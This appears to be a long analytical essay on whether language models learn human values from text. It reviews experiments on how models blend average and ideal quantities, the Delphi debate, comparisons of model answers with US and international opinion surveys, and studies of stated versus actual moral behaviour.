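The version published as *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025) extends the test to 500 quantities in ten domains, from graffiti incidents to glasses of water. Sivaprasad and colleagues removed 10 quantities for which the prompts failed and 46 for which GPT-4 gave the same average and ideal. For 304 of the remaining 444, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average. Chance alone would produce this about five times in 10¹⁵.

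That rules out luck, but not a habit of giving small numbers, whose effect would look more significant with more questions. The fractions alone can't show whether the habit persisted, and the appendix of the expanded preprint still includes the old results, with their samples near 3. A better test would compare GPT-4's score with the score from always giving the same answer, or look separately at quantities whose ideal is above the average, where a habit of giving small numbers would usually work against the effect.

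The larger test also included base models. In Llama-3-70B, 72.6 per cent of samples fell on the ideal side before post-training and 77.7 per cent after. In Llama-2-7B, the smallest model, the share rose from 53.9 per cent, which is not clearly different from chance, to 60.7 per cent. If these figures measure a real pull toward the ideal, much of it comes from pretraining text, and post-training adds to it. The researchers suggest this too, but a 2025 summary of *A Theory of LLM Sampling* still lists the origin of the ideals as an open question. If post-training causes models to sample improperly from a distribution, improper sampling is a less likely explanation for the base models' results.

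### An invented hobby

The better evidence for a pull comes from numbers nowhere near 3. The researchers told GPT-4 about a fictional hobby, "glubbing", and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, with a grade from A+ to D− beside each. The hours came from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. In one condition more hours earned a better grade, and doctors recommended glubbing as much as possible. In another, fewer hours earned a better grade and doctors warned of health risks. In a control condition the best grades went to hours near the mean. GPT-4 then gave either the average or a sample, 100 times for each condition:

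| Best grades go to | Reported average | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| High numbers | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Low numbers | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Numbers near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

GPT-4 calculated the average correctly every time, so arithmetic errors don't explain the shift in its samples. Random grades or no grades produced no significant shift. The shift was larger downwards (8.5 hours) than upwards (1.8 hours). When high numbers earned the best grades, the samples still shifted upwards, to an average of 46.98, even if the prompt warned against sampling higher than was likely.

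Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, did not behave this way. When low numbers were ideal, its samples were significantly higher than its reported average, while the theory predicts lower ones. Its samples were also much higher, about 54, when high numbers were ideal.

The glubbing experiment shows that a value judgement in the prompt can affect a model's answer to a question that didn't ask for one. Because the prompt supplied the ideal, the experiment can't show what ideals a model has learned from its training text. The model was asked to "pick a sample number to represent glubbing hours", and a cooperative person might reasonably think that a list full of grades and medical advice was meant to influence the choice.

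### Recovery times and good examples

In two further experiments, the model has to supply the ideal itself. In the first, the researchers told GPT-4 to act as a doctor and estimate recovery times, in weeks, for 35 sets of four symptoms. For 26 of the sets, its sample differed from the average it gave in the direction of its ideal. For abdominal pain, cramping, bloating and changed bowel habits, GPT-4 gave an average of 3.7 weeks, an ideal of 2.2 and a sample of 2.5. If the average was right, a hospital that planned its beds around such a sample would discharge patients too early.

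Many of the other shifts were tiny. For several sets of symptoms, GPT-4 gave an average of 12.5 weeks and put both the ideal and the sample at 12, possibly because it gave a range for the average and a round number for the others. It gave almost exactly the same figures for tremors, stiffness, slowed movement and balance problems, the classic signs of Parkinson's disease, from which people don't recover in twelve weeks. The "average" is the model's own figure, not a medical statistic, so the experiment compares two of its answers with each other.

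The second experiment follows Bear and Knobe's work on prototypes, the examples people consider most typical of a category. GPT-4 rated six descriptions in each of eight categories for how average, how ideal and how good an example each was. One described a pristine hospital overlooking the mountains, with world-class doctors and a spa. GPT-4 rated it 0.5 for average and 7 for ideal on a scale from 0 to 7. It scored 5.5 as a "good example" of a hospital but 2.5 as a "paradigmatic" or "prototypical" one.

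Across the descriptions, the combined rating fell on the ideal side of the average in 39 of 46 cases. The hospital case suggests that some of this shift comes from the word "good", which can mean either typical or excellent. But the other two ratings were well above 0.5, so the word doesn't explain the whole shift.

Together, the experiments make it likely that ideals influence some answers that look purely factual, but the size of the influence is unclear. A tendency to expect people to behave more rationally than they do could push answers in a similar direction.

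### Why counting moral statements cannot show that they are correct

A model that perfectly separated claims about what is common from claims about what is right could report that 95 per cent of the relevant sentences in its corpus call some practice wrong. That is still a fact about sentences, and concluding that the practice is wrong requires a further premise, such as "whatever 95 per cent of writers condemn is wrong". This is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", and a larger corpus doesn't narrow it. Many books contain some form of that premise, but its presence in the corpus is also just a fact about sentences.

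Agreement among many people can be evidence that a moral view is right, but this depends on how reliable and independent their judgments are. Condorcet's jury theorem describes how reliability affects a majority vote. If 101 people judge independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time when each person is right 55 per cent of the time, but only about 16 per cent of the time when each is right 45 per cent of the time. In the second case, the majority's verdict is evidence for the opposite view. We can't tell from the number of people who agree whether they are better or worse than chance on a given moral question. Moral opinions are also far from independent, since people learn them from one another.

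We can check witnesses' past accounts against events, but we have no agreed record of moral facts for checking a society's judgements. Later generations do often believe that an earlier majority was wrong. Most of us would still rely on common moral opinion in everyday cases, and that seems sensible, but we would be assuming that this opinion is reliable.

Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, also deny that statistical regularity makes something a norm. But they argue that machine-written phrases can gain the force of norms when people and institutions keep adopting them. If assistants often described a certain amount of screen time as normal, parents might begin to feel that they ought to keep to it, even though its frequency did not justify it.

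All of this is consistent with the claim that text contains information about human values. Stated preferences, revealed preferences and idealised values are all facts about people, and text can be evidence of them whether or not the values are correct. The difference between what people value and what is right matters when someone uses a model's answer to decide what to do.

### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, is the best-known attempt to train a model directly on moral judgements. Liwei Jiang and colleagues trained it on about 1.7 million judgements from existing datasets, mostly made by crowd workers in the United States. A user could type a short description of an action and receive a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

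Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised this approach in a response to the Delphi paper and in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). Their main objection was that the data are descriptive but the output is normative. The datasets record what some people said about some situations, but a model trained on them outputs "it's wrong", which doesn't mean "most of our annotators would call this wrong". Training on pooled judgements therefore presents an average opinion as if it had moral authority, and hides disagreement among the annotators.

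Delphi's creators replied that they meant to describe people's moral judgements, not prescribe correct ones, and they warned users not to take its answers as advice. They also appealed to an early proposal by the philosopher John Rawls that ethics might start from the judgements people actually make. They argued that AI systems already act in situations with moral stakes, so leaving them ignorant of human norms isn't a neutral choice.

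The reply is convincing as a defence of the research. Knowing what people would call wrong is useful, and a system could hardly follow a norm it couldn't recognise. The appeal to Rawls is weaker. He meant the considered judgements of competent people in conditions that favour clear thinking, followed by a search for principles that explain those judgements. A crowd worker's quick verdict is at best a starting point for that process. Talat and colleagues also seem right that a warning doesn't determine how a verdict is used. A developer who lets "it's wrong" block an action has adopted the premise that pooled opinion should decide, even if the system comes with a disclaimer.

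### What separate answers show

The experiments that suggest models blend the common with the ideal also contain good evidence that models can tell the two apart, which a model that had learned a single blended notion of "normal" could not do. GPT-4 estimated that people tell 8.46 lies a week and gave the ideal as zero. It gave different figures for the average and the ideal for 444 of the 490 quantities on which the prompts worked, and its reported average for glubbing stayed at 45 however the researchers assigned the grades.

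Some base models also gave distinct averages and ideals, and the test could score only those models. At least part of the distinction therefore probably comes from pretraining text. This is plausible because the corpus has many passages, from sermons to public health leaflets, that contrast what people do with what they should do. The objection that text mixes the two is right about individual sentences, but it does not show that a model can't separate them across a whole corpus.

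The separate answers give less reason to think GPT-4 was accurate. Its ideal was zero for 19 of the 36 quantities in the first test, while people's average ideal was zero for only one of 39. People put the ideal share of high-school students who drink underage at 13.71 per cent, and GPT-4 put it at zero. Perhaps people allowed for what is realistic, or perhaps text and post-training both favour the answer a school would officially give. The model had learned that the ideal differs from the average, but not what these participants considered ideal. Other groups might have named different ideals.

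Prompts that use the words "average" or "ideal" also specify which figure is wanted, but most requests don't. For example, someone might ask an assistant how long a patient takes to recover, or what people normally spend on a wedding, without saying which of the two they want. A model that can separate the average from the ideal when asked may still blend them in its answer to such a question. Similarly, the base models in the experiments on moral standards could name the difference between cruelty and rudeness but judged both in largely the same way. For factual questions, explicitly asking for the average is a simple remedy.

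Moral questions have no equivalent remedy, because asking a model what is ideal retrieves what writers call ideal. A model that correctly reports both what is common and what is considered ideal has separated what is common from what is praised. If a society's writers all admired a cruel custom, the model could accurately report how often people practised it and how highly they thought of it, but neither answer would settle whether anyone should practise it.

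## Comparisons with opinion surveys within and between countries

A model can give a single answer about what people consider ideal only if people agree, and often they don't. Two objections to the claim that text contains human values are that the people who wrote the corpus hold conflicting moralities, and that some cultures have written far more of it than others. Researchers can use opinion surveys to test how much this matters, because pollsters ask carefully chosen samples of people the same questions and record how many give each answer.

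### How to compare a model with a population

Researchers usually give a model the survey question as multiple choice. They then record the probability it assigns to each option, or ask the question many times and count the answers. Either method produces a distribution of answers that they can compare with people's.

Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of people choose them. Researchers commonly use one of these measures of distance:

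- Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.
- Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps along the scale each answer would have to move.
- Jensen–Shannon distance uses entropy to compare each distribution with the average of the two. Like total variation, it ignores the order of the options.

The order of the answer options can matter a lot. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is much closer to them than one that always answers "not at all". Only Wasserstein distance reflects this difference.

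Some studies compare only averages, which can hide the difference between a model that has learned the spread of opinion and one that always gives the same answer. With the options numbered from 1 to 4, people's average answer in the example is 2. A model that always picks the second option has the same average, even though 70 per cent of people picked something else.

### Americans and the models of 2022 and 2023

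Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models with the US public and with 60 groups within it. They used 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, on topics from guns to personal relationships. For each question with N options, they turned the Wasserstein distance W into a score:

1 − W / (N − 1).

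A score of 1 is a perfect match. By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The scores below are for two OpenAI models, a base model called davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-003.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
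| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and the post-trained model was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. Yet the post-trained model matched every group, including liberals, less closely than the base model did. It typically gave one option a probability of more than 99 per cent. Its approval of Joe Biden, for instance, was nearly unanimous, although liberals disagree with one another more than that. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 came close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates but did not reproduce the variation in their answers.

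The base models' higher scores are weaker evidence of knowledge than they look, because hedging can raise a model's score. In the four-option example, a model that knew nothing about the question and gave every option 25 per cent would score 0.83, while one that always chose the second option would score 0.73. Ada, a much smaller base model than davinci, scored higher than davinci for every ideological and income group. It was also the only model that didn't generally improve when the researchers told it which group to answer for. One would expect this from a model that spreads its answers widely on every question.

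A better test is whether a model's answers change appropriately when the prompt names a group. The researchers chose 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, and named the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier question, in a short biography, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models' answers moved closer to the group's, but by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst were still matched worst.

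Every model poorly matched the opinions of several groups, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people and frequent worshippers. Almost none of the raters OpenAI described for an earlier model were 65 or over, which might explain the result for post-trained models. It can't explain the result for base models, so either these groups wrote less of the corpus or the models fail to reproduce what they wrote.

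### Many biases in one model

A year earlier, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) had reached a more optimistic conclusion about the original GPT-3 in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each participant in several US surveys, with details such as ideology, party, race, sex and income, and had the model continue it. In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe a party's supporters. Given the backstory of a young, white, upper-class man who was a strong Republican, it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. Given the backstory of an extremely liberal Hispanic man, it described Republicans as ignorant, racist, misogynist and homophobic.

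The researchers then showed 7,675 lists, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to 2,873 judges. The judges thought that people had written 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's, a difference easily explained by chance. Argyle and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 contains many biases rather than one, and that a backstory selects among them.

Passing as human on a four-word list is fairly easy, since a stereotype of how Republicans talk about Democrats would probably pass too. But the result shows that a base model trained on conflicting opinions can keep them apart and associate them with different kinds of speaker.

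Argyle and colleagues also saw that the corpus gives the wrong weight to each kind of speaker. Write V for an opinion and B for a person's background. The share of a population that holds the opinion is

P(V) = Σ P(V|B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. Suppose young people write 80 per cent of the text about a proposed law and 70 per cent of them favour it, while 40 per cent of older people do. A model that simply reflected the text would put support at 64 per cent. If each group is half the population, the correct figure is 55 per cent. Argyle and colleagues' solution, which they call silicon sampling, takes P(V|B) from the model and P(B) from a nationally representative survey. This corrects for who writes more, but only if the model has learned accurately what each group thinks.

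### Models that can describe opinion but not sample from it

Silicon sampling assumes that each answer is like one from a randomly chosen person who fits the backstory. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, posted in July 2026, shows that post-trained models don't answer this way. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent, it answered A in all 200 trials. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 per cent of trials.

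They then tested GPT-4o on 100 of the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. In the standard procedure, 100 personas, defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party, each answered once. In the alternative, they asked the model once for the percentage of the population that would choose each option. The average total variation distance from the real answers was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 for the single request.

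The personas failed largely because each one's answers hardly varied. When the researchers asked the same persona the same question 50 times, 57 per cent of the combinations of persona and question produced the same answer every time. Real people who share those six characteristics disagree. Using the characteristics of actual Pew respondents didn't help; the error was 0.48.

Post-training seems to cause most of this. The researchers asked three base models and their post-trained versions to sample from five stated distributions, and measured the average total variation from the target:

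| Model family | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

In another family, OLMo-2, the error grew at each stage of post-training, from 0.24 to 0.44. A version of Qwen trained on much more text, but not taught to follow instructions, sampled about as well as the base model. None of the base models sampled very accurately, though, so post-training worsened an existing weakness.

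It is easy to describe opinion more accurately than the personas did. If people split 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent over five options, a guess of 20 per cent for each is wrong by 0.30, so an error of 0.22 doesn't suggest precise knowledge. Better evidence comes from a variation in which the researchers shuffled the options and reworded the question for each persona. The overall error fell to 0.36, and the differences between Democratic and Republican personas correlated at 0.68 with the real differences between the parties. Guessing the same share for every option could not have produced that correlation. The model still got the direction of the difference wrong on about a quarter of the questions.

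The problem persists with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares a quick and a slow way of simulating respondents with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and finds that the responses from both still differ meaningfully from those of human samples.

A post-trained model that always gives the same opinion may still have learned how opinion is distributed, so judging it by its repeated answers can underestimate what it learned from the text. Evaluations should ask the model to estimate the distribution as well as to answer the question.

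### Whether disagreement is noise or information

Conflicting moral statements can reflect real disagreement about values, which averaging would hide. Averaging works well for noise. If ten thermometers in a room give slightly different readings, their average is probably close to the true temperature. But if half of a population strongly agrees that abortion is wrong and half strongly disagrees, the average is a neutral view that nobody holds.

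Disagreement is informative when the text shows who holds each view. Suppose that half of writers favour a policy and half oppose it. A model that knows nothing about a page's writer has one bit of uncertainty about which side the writer takes. If 90 per cent of one party favours the policy and 90 per cent of the other opposes it, knowing the writer's party reduces the uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. A model that can work out the party from the newspaper's name or the writer's choice of words will therefore predict the page better. Pretraining thus rewards models for learning which values go with which speakers, and the experiments on GPT-3's backstories suggest that they learn this to some extent.

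The signal is less reliable than the example implies, because outsiders write a lot of the text about any group. A Democrat may have written a page that begins "Republicans believe". A model trained on text from both parties can confuse what a group thinks with what its opponents say it thinks. The risk is greater for small or unpopular groups, since outsiders may have written most of the text about them in the corpus.

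Even a perfect account of who values what would not settle whose values should count, or how much. Silicon sampling gets its weights from a survey. A corpus probably contains census tables, so a model could learn from it how many Mormons or widows there are. But those counts don't establish that a machine should give each person equal weight. Someone might instead give more weight to the people a decision affects most, or to those who know most about it.

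The corpus also contains writing on that question, including constitutions, defences of majority rule, and arguments for the authority of scripture or of experts. These conflict too, and a machine that used them to settle the conflict would again have to decide how to weight them.

This regress may be less of a problem in practice than in theory. People who disagree bitterly about abortion often accept the result of the same election, so people may agree more about fair procedures than about the issues themselves. A model could identify procedures that most groups would accept. Relying on what most groups accept is still a choice about whose views count, but fewer people would probably object to it than to a direct choice between their moralities.

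### Whose answers models give by default

Comparisons between countries test the objection about overrepresented cultures. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared answers from OpenAI's GPT with World Values Survey answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations, collected between 2017 and 2022. The researchers asked GPT each question 1,000 times and compared the answers on 262 items. GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

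They also measured, for each nation, how strongly GPT's average answers correlated with people's. This similarity was lower for nations culturally more distant from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance. Similarity rose with national income per person (0.85) and, somewhat less closely, with the share of people who use the internet (0.69). These correlations are consistent with internet use being the cause, but they can't show that it is, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways.

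The same skew appeared in a task that doesn't mention values. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", some people pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while others pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices over 20 such sets were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. Atari and colleagues describe the model's psychology as WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic).

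Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a post-trained model from Anthropic. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, combines 2,203 questions from Pew's international polls with 353 from the World Values Survey. They scored the similarity between the model's answers and each country's as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, averaged over the questions. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

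The model's answers were closest to those of the United States, but they could still differ widely from them. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35 per cent. In the surveys, 41.2 per cent of Americans chose it, along with 48.7 per cent of Turks and 83.1 per cent of Russians. Atari and colleagues likewise found that GPT was an outlier among all the nations on two of the main dimensions along which survey answers vary. Zhang and colleagues also found that advanced models cluster outside the range of human groups. It is therefore reasonable to say that models' answers lean Western, but no actual population answers as they do.

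Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared five OpenAI models with 107 countries and territories. They used ten questions that social scientists combine into a two-dimensional map. One axis runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A model's bias towards or away from a country is the straight-line distance between their positions on the map:

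d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²).

GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned towards self-expression values, but they varied more on the traditional–secular axis.

Later studies mostly agree about the direction of the skew. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model's moral judgements with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and again found the best match for WEIRD countries. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports an experiment that prompted models to estimate people's moral concerns in different nations. The models consistently overestimated the concerns of people in Western countries. The bias therefore affects at least some of models' estimates about people, as well as their default answers.

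### Summaries that drifted towards America

For *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3, a base model, to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works whose values differed from mainstream American ones. They ran these tests between June and October 2021. About 93 per cent of GPT-3's training text was in English.

One text came from Australia's firearms law, which treats gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. One of GPT-3's six summaries included a warning that the government would eventually take away everyone's guns and that people would lose the right to defend themselves. The summary also included a call for Australians to ask their representatives to vote against the bill. Johnson and colleagues compare this with survey answers, in which 28.3 per cent of Americans and 4.7 per cent of Australians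 said they had carried a knife, gun or other weapon for security.

One of the other summaries blamed the Greens, a political party, but four kept the law's values reasonably well, so most readers of a typical summary would not have noticed any drift. The results were worse for two other texts. Only three of nine summaries preserved Simone de Beauvoir's criticism of men who want women to resist just enough to make their submission satisfying, and one turned it into dating advice about women's attraction to dangerous men. GPT-3 also wrote 20 summaries of a speech in which Angela Merkel defended taking in refugees by appealing to Germany's constitution. About half changed the speech's values, and one turned it into a call for limits on immigration. Summaries kept the values of United Nations and UNESCO documents better, perhaps because the documents' drafters had already negotiated wording that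 many countries could accept.

Some of these errors have other explanations. GPT-3 often misread texts, and in several runs it produced nonsense. Because the researchers chose texts that conflict with mainstream American values, a large error in a summary had a good chance of looking like a shift towards those values. Running the same test on American texts that conflict with, say, French values would show whether the drift has a consistent direction. Opposition to gun control and immigration also exists in Australia and Germany. Johnson and colleagues present their examples as illustrations, not as estimates of how often drift occurs.

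The experiment is still useful because it rules out some causes. GPT-3 had the Australian law in its prompt, so it didn't lack the relevant text, and it had undergone very little post-training. When it did reverse the law's values, it was probably because familiar arguments about guns influenced its summary more than the text of the law did.

### Separating the causes of the skew

A skew towards Western answers could arise in at least three ways. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, distinguishes gaps in the data from a model's tendency to amplify whatever is most common in it, and both from the diversity lost in post-training. The distinction matters because each cause has a different remedy, and only a gap in the data would mean that the text lacks the information. The causes also predict different experimental results:

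| Cause | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The text about a culture's values is missing | Naming the culture doesn't make answers accurate |
| The text exists, but more common text outweighs it by default | Naming the culture makes answers much more accurate |
| Post-training shifts the answers | A base model and its post-trained version differ |

Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the surveys from 2.42 to 1.57 and improved its answers for 71 per cent of countries. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. Although Arabic is the main language of less than 1 per cent of Common Crawl's pages, the model had evidently learned a good deal about how Jordanians answer these ten questions but didn't use it by default.

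*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a comparable result by C. Wang, based on the European Social Survey. The median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 without a country label and 0.52 with one. Results like these suggest that a substantial part of the skew arises because relevant text is outweighed by other text rather than missing.

Some of the models' information about Jordan may come from the surveys themselves, since researchers publish and discuss the results. That would still be information about values in text, but from a few reports by social scientists rather than the everyday writing of Jordanians. Models would not have this source for a country that had never been surveyed.

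For other countries, naming the country made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. The result for Finland shows that the model's default answers resembled those of Finns even though it lacked an accurate picture of Finns. If it had one, it could have kept its default answers when asked to be Finnish.

The study by Durmus and colleagues has an even clearer example of a model misrepresenting a country's opinions. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31 per cent of Russians called it unacceptable, almost the same as the share of Americans. When told to answer as a Russian would, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 per cent, with the explanation that Russians tend to hold traditional views. It gave "acceptable" 0.5 per cent, while 42.1 per cent of Russians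 chose that answer. Durmus and colleagues suggest that the model may have had too little text from Russia and relied on superficial associations. If so, what outsiders write about Russians partly hid the lack of Russian text. Post-training might also have contributed by making the model too confident in one answer.

Changing the language of the question didn't reliably bring out a culture's views in two studies, though it seems a more natural way to do so because people mostly write for others who speak their language. Durmus and colleagues translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. The answers didn't move closer to those of the corresponding countries. Even in Russian, they were still closer to the views of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Vicario and colleagues found that their model's moral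 judgements varied with the language, but not in a way that preserved the differences between countries.

There may be too little text in these languages for a model to learn the values of the people who wrote it. Another possibility is that a model learns one set of default answers, mostly from English text or English-speaking raters, and gives them in whatever language the user chooses. This second explanation probably accounts for part of the result, since naming Russia in English shifted the answers and asking in Russian didn't. Translating a question into Russian doesn't indicate that the user wants a Russian view.

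The evidence about post-training is mixed. In comparisons within the United States, it coincided with a shift in OpenAI's models from the views of moderate and lower-income Americans to those of liberal and higher-income Americans. In comparisons between countries, Durmus and colleagues found that the amount of training on people's ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions their model resembled. Tao and colleagues suggest that people's ratings made GPT-3.5 more secular than GPT-3, but Santurkar and colleagues classify the GPT-3 version they used, text-davinci-002, as already trained on human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback.

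Chinese models offer another test, because Chinese developers post-train their own models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries, and concludes that American values persist in the Chinese models. This makes it less likely that the values of American companies' staff and raters are the whole explanation. Post-training could still explain the result, since a Chinese developer might train on answers from American models.

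The experiments best support the second cause, because naming a country often helps a great deal. Missing or second-hand text could plausibly explain the cases where it doesn't. Post-training clearly narrows the range of a model's answers, but it is harder to determine how much it contributes to the skew between countries without more comparisons of base and post-trained models.

### How reliable the cultural scores are

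All of these comparisons assume that a model's answers to survey questions are reasonably stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five post-trained models on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer. Neither change should affect a person's view on, for example, whether men make better business executives.

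The models' answers changed when the format changed. With answers put on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-point scale, and changing the format often had a larger effect. A study that used only one format could therefore place a model nearer to one country than another for reasons unrelated to culture.

Khan and colleagues also found that how closely a model matched a culture on a few dimensions was a poor predictor of how closely it matched on others. Santurkar and colleagues had found a similar inconsistency within the United States, where models with generally liberal answers gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion. When Khan and colleagues told models to take a cultural perspective, the answers were erratic and followed patterns unlike those of people, even with carefully optimised prompts.

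Forcing a choice can also create an apparent value, because a model that is indifferent must still pick an option. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues later reported that the study's main findings did not replicate when a model could say that it was indifferent.

These results undermine precise claims, such as the claim that GPT-4o is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands, or that one model is slightly more Western than another. They are weaker evidence against the finding that models' default answers resemble those of rich Western countries more than those of Jordan or Ethiopia. The standard deviation of 0.114 describes how far a typical country lies from the average, and the most distant countries differ by much more. The skew toward Western answers also appears with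 different surveys, developers and measures of distance. A preference for the first option on a list, for example, could explain the skew only if it coincided with Western opinion in all of them.

Still, few of these studies varied the format as thoroughly as Khan and colleagues did. Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options and tried other prompts and reached the same conclusions, but they studied only the United States. Tao and colleagues averaged results over ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "average human being" and "world citizen", but kept the questions the same.

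The large improvement for Jordan and the erratic answers under cultural prompts are also compatible, because Tao and colleagues measured averages over ten questions, and a model can get an average right while answering individual questions in ways Jordanians would not. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) finds that models give different countries similar scores, near the middle of nearly every cultural dimension and far from the survey results. Naming a country therefore elicits some real information about it, but much less than a faithful simulation of its people would require.

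### What people tell interviewers

A perfect match with a survey would show only that a model had learned people's stated preferences. The World Values Survey collects most of its answers face to face in people's homes, and some respondents probably adjust their answers to please the interviewer. Santurkar and colleagues note that the Pew panel behind their questions has also had problems with socially desirable answers. A model could match every poll about honesty in the candid and boastful societies and still fail to distinguish them, because people in both make the same claims.

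Atari and colleagues, however, cite evidence that a nation's answers to the World Values Survey strongly predict its levels of corruption and electoral fraud and the size of its shadow economy. This relationship is between national averages, so it could hold even if most people everywhere overstated their honesty by similar amounts.

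## Comparisons with what people actually do

Surveys can't show whether people live by their answers. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) opens with Bertrand Russell's remark that people have one morality that they preach but do not practise, and another that they practise but seldom preach. If Russell was right, a corpus should contain much more about the first morality than the second. To check this, researchers need to compare records of what people did with what people say and what models predict.

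### Real and imagined shocks

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a real version of the trolley problem in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. In the thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the staged version, 192 students came one at a time to a laboratory with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other held one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read a description of the situation and said whether they would press the button.

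Among the students who imagined the choice, 34 per cent said they would not press to spare the five mice. In the laboratory only 16 per cent did not press, so a prediction based on the imagined answers would have been about twice the actual figure.

All the students had also judged ten standard written dilemmas, rating on a five-point scale how much they approved of sacrificing one person to save several. Each extra point of approval roughly doubled the odds that a student would say they would press the button in the imagined case. In the real case, each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing it by 1.35, which could easily be due to chance.

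That second finding is weaker than it looks. Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) agree that the experiment can't settle whether the groups differ, because it had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

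The students may also have doubted that the shocks would come. At the debriefing they reported having been, on average, 55 per cent sure that none would, though hindsight may have raised this figure. The results did not depend on how sceptical a student was, and most students said they had felt very uncomfortable. Still, the "real" choice was probably partly hypothetical for many of them.

Later experiments used human victims. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports an experiment in which 794 participants chose between letting two people receive painful shocks and shocking a third person instead. Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, written by researchers who ran such an experiment, describes the connection between hypothetical answers and real choices as "only very modest". Some of their participants thought that pain is less distressing in a group than alone,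 a consideration that the usual written dilemmas leave out.

Bostyn and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the gap. People may answer hypothetical questions partly to look virtuous, in which case they might know how they would really act and hide it, like the pretenders in the boastful society. Or they may never have faced such a choice and may misjudge themselves. In that case, even a corpus of honest writing would be wrong about what the writers would do, and a learner could not correct the error by discounting for self-flattery.

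### Free writing and questionnaires

Dilemmas and surveys ask people for a particular kind of answer, while most of a corpus is text people chose to write. In *Values in Words* (2015), Ryan Boyd and colleagues compared survey answers with free writing. They had 767 people write freely about their values and everyday behaviour, and complete a standard values questionnaire. The values in the free writing predicted the reported behaviour better than the questionnaire did.

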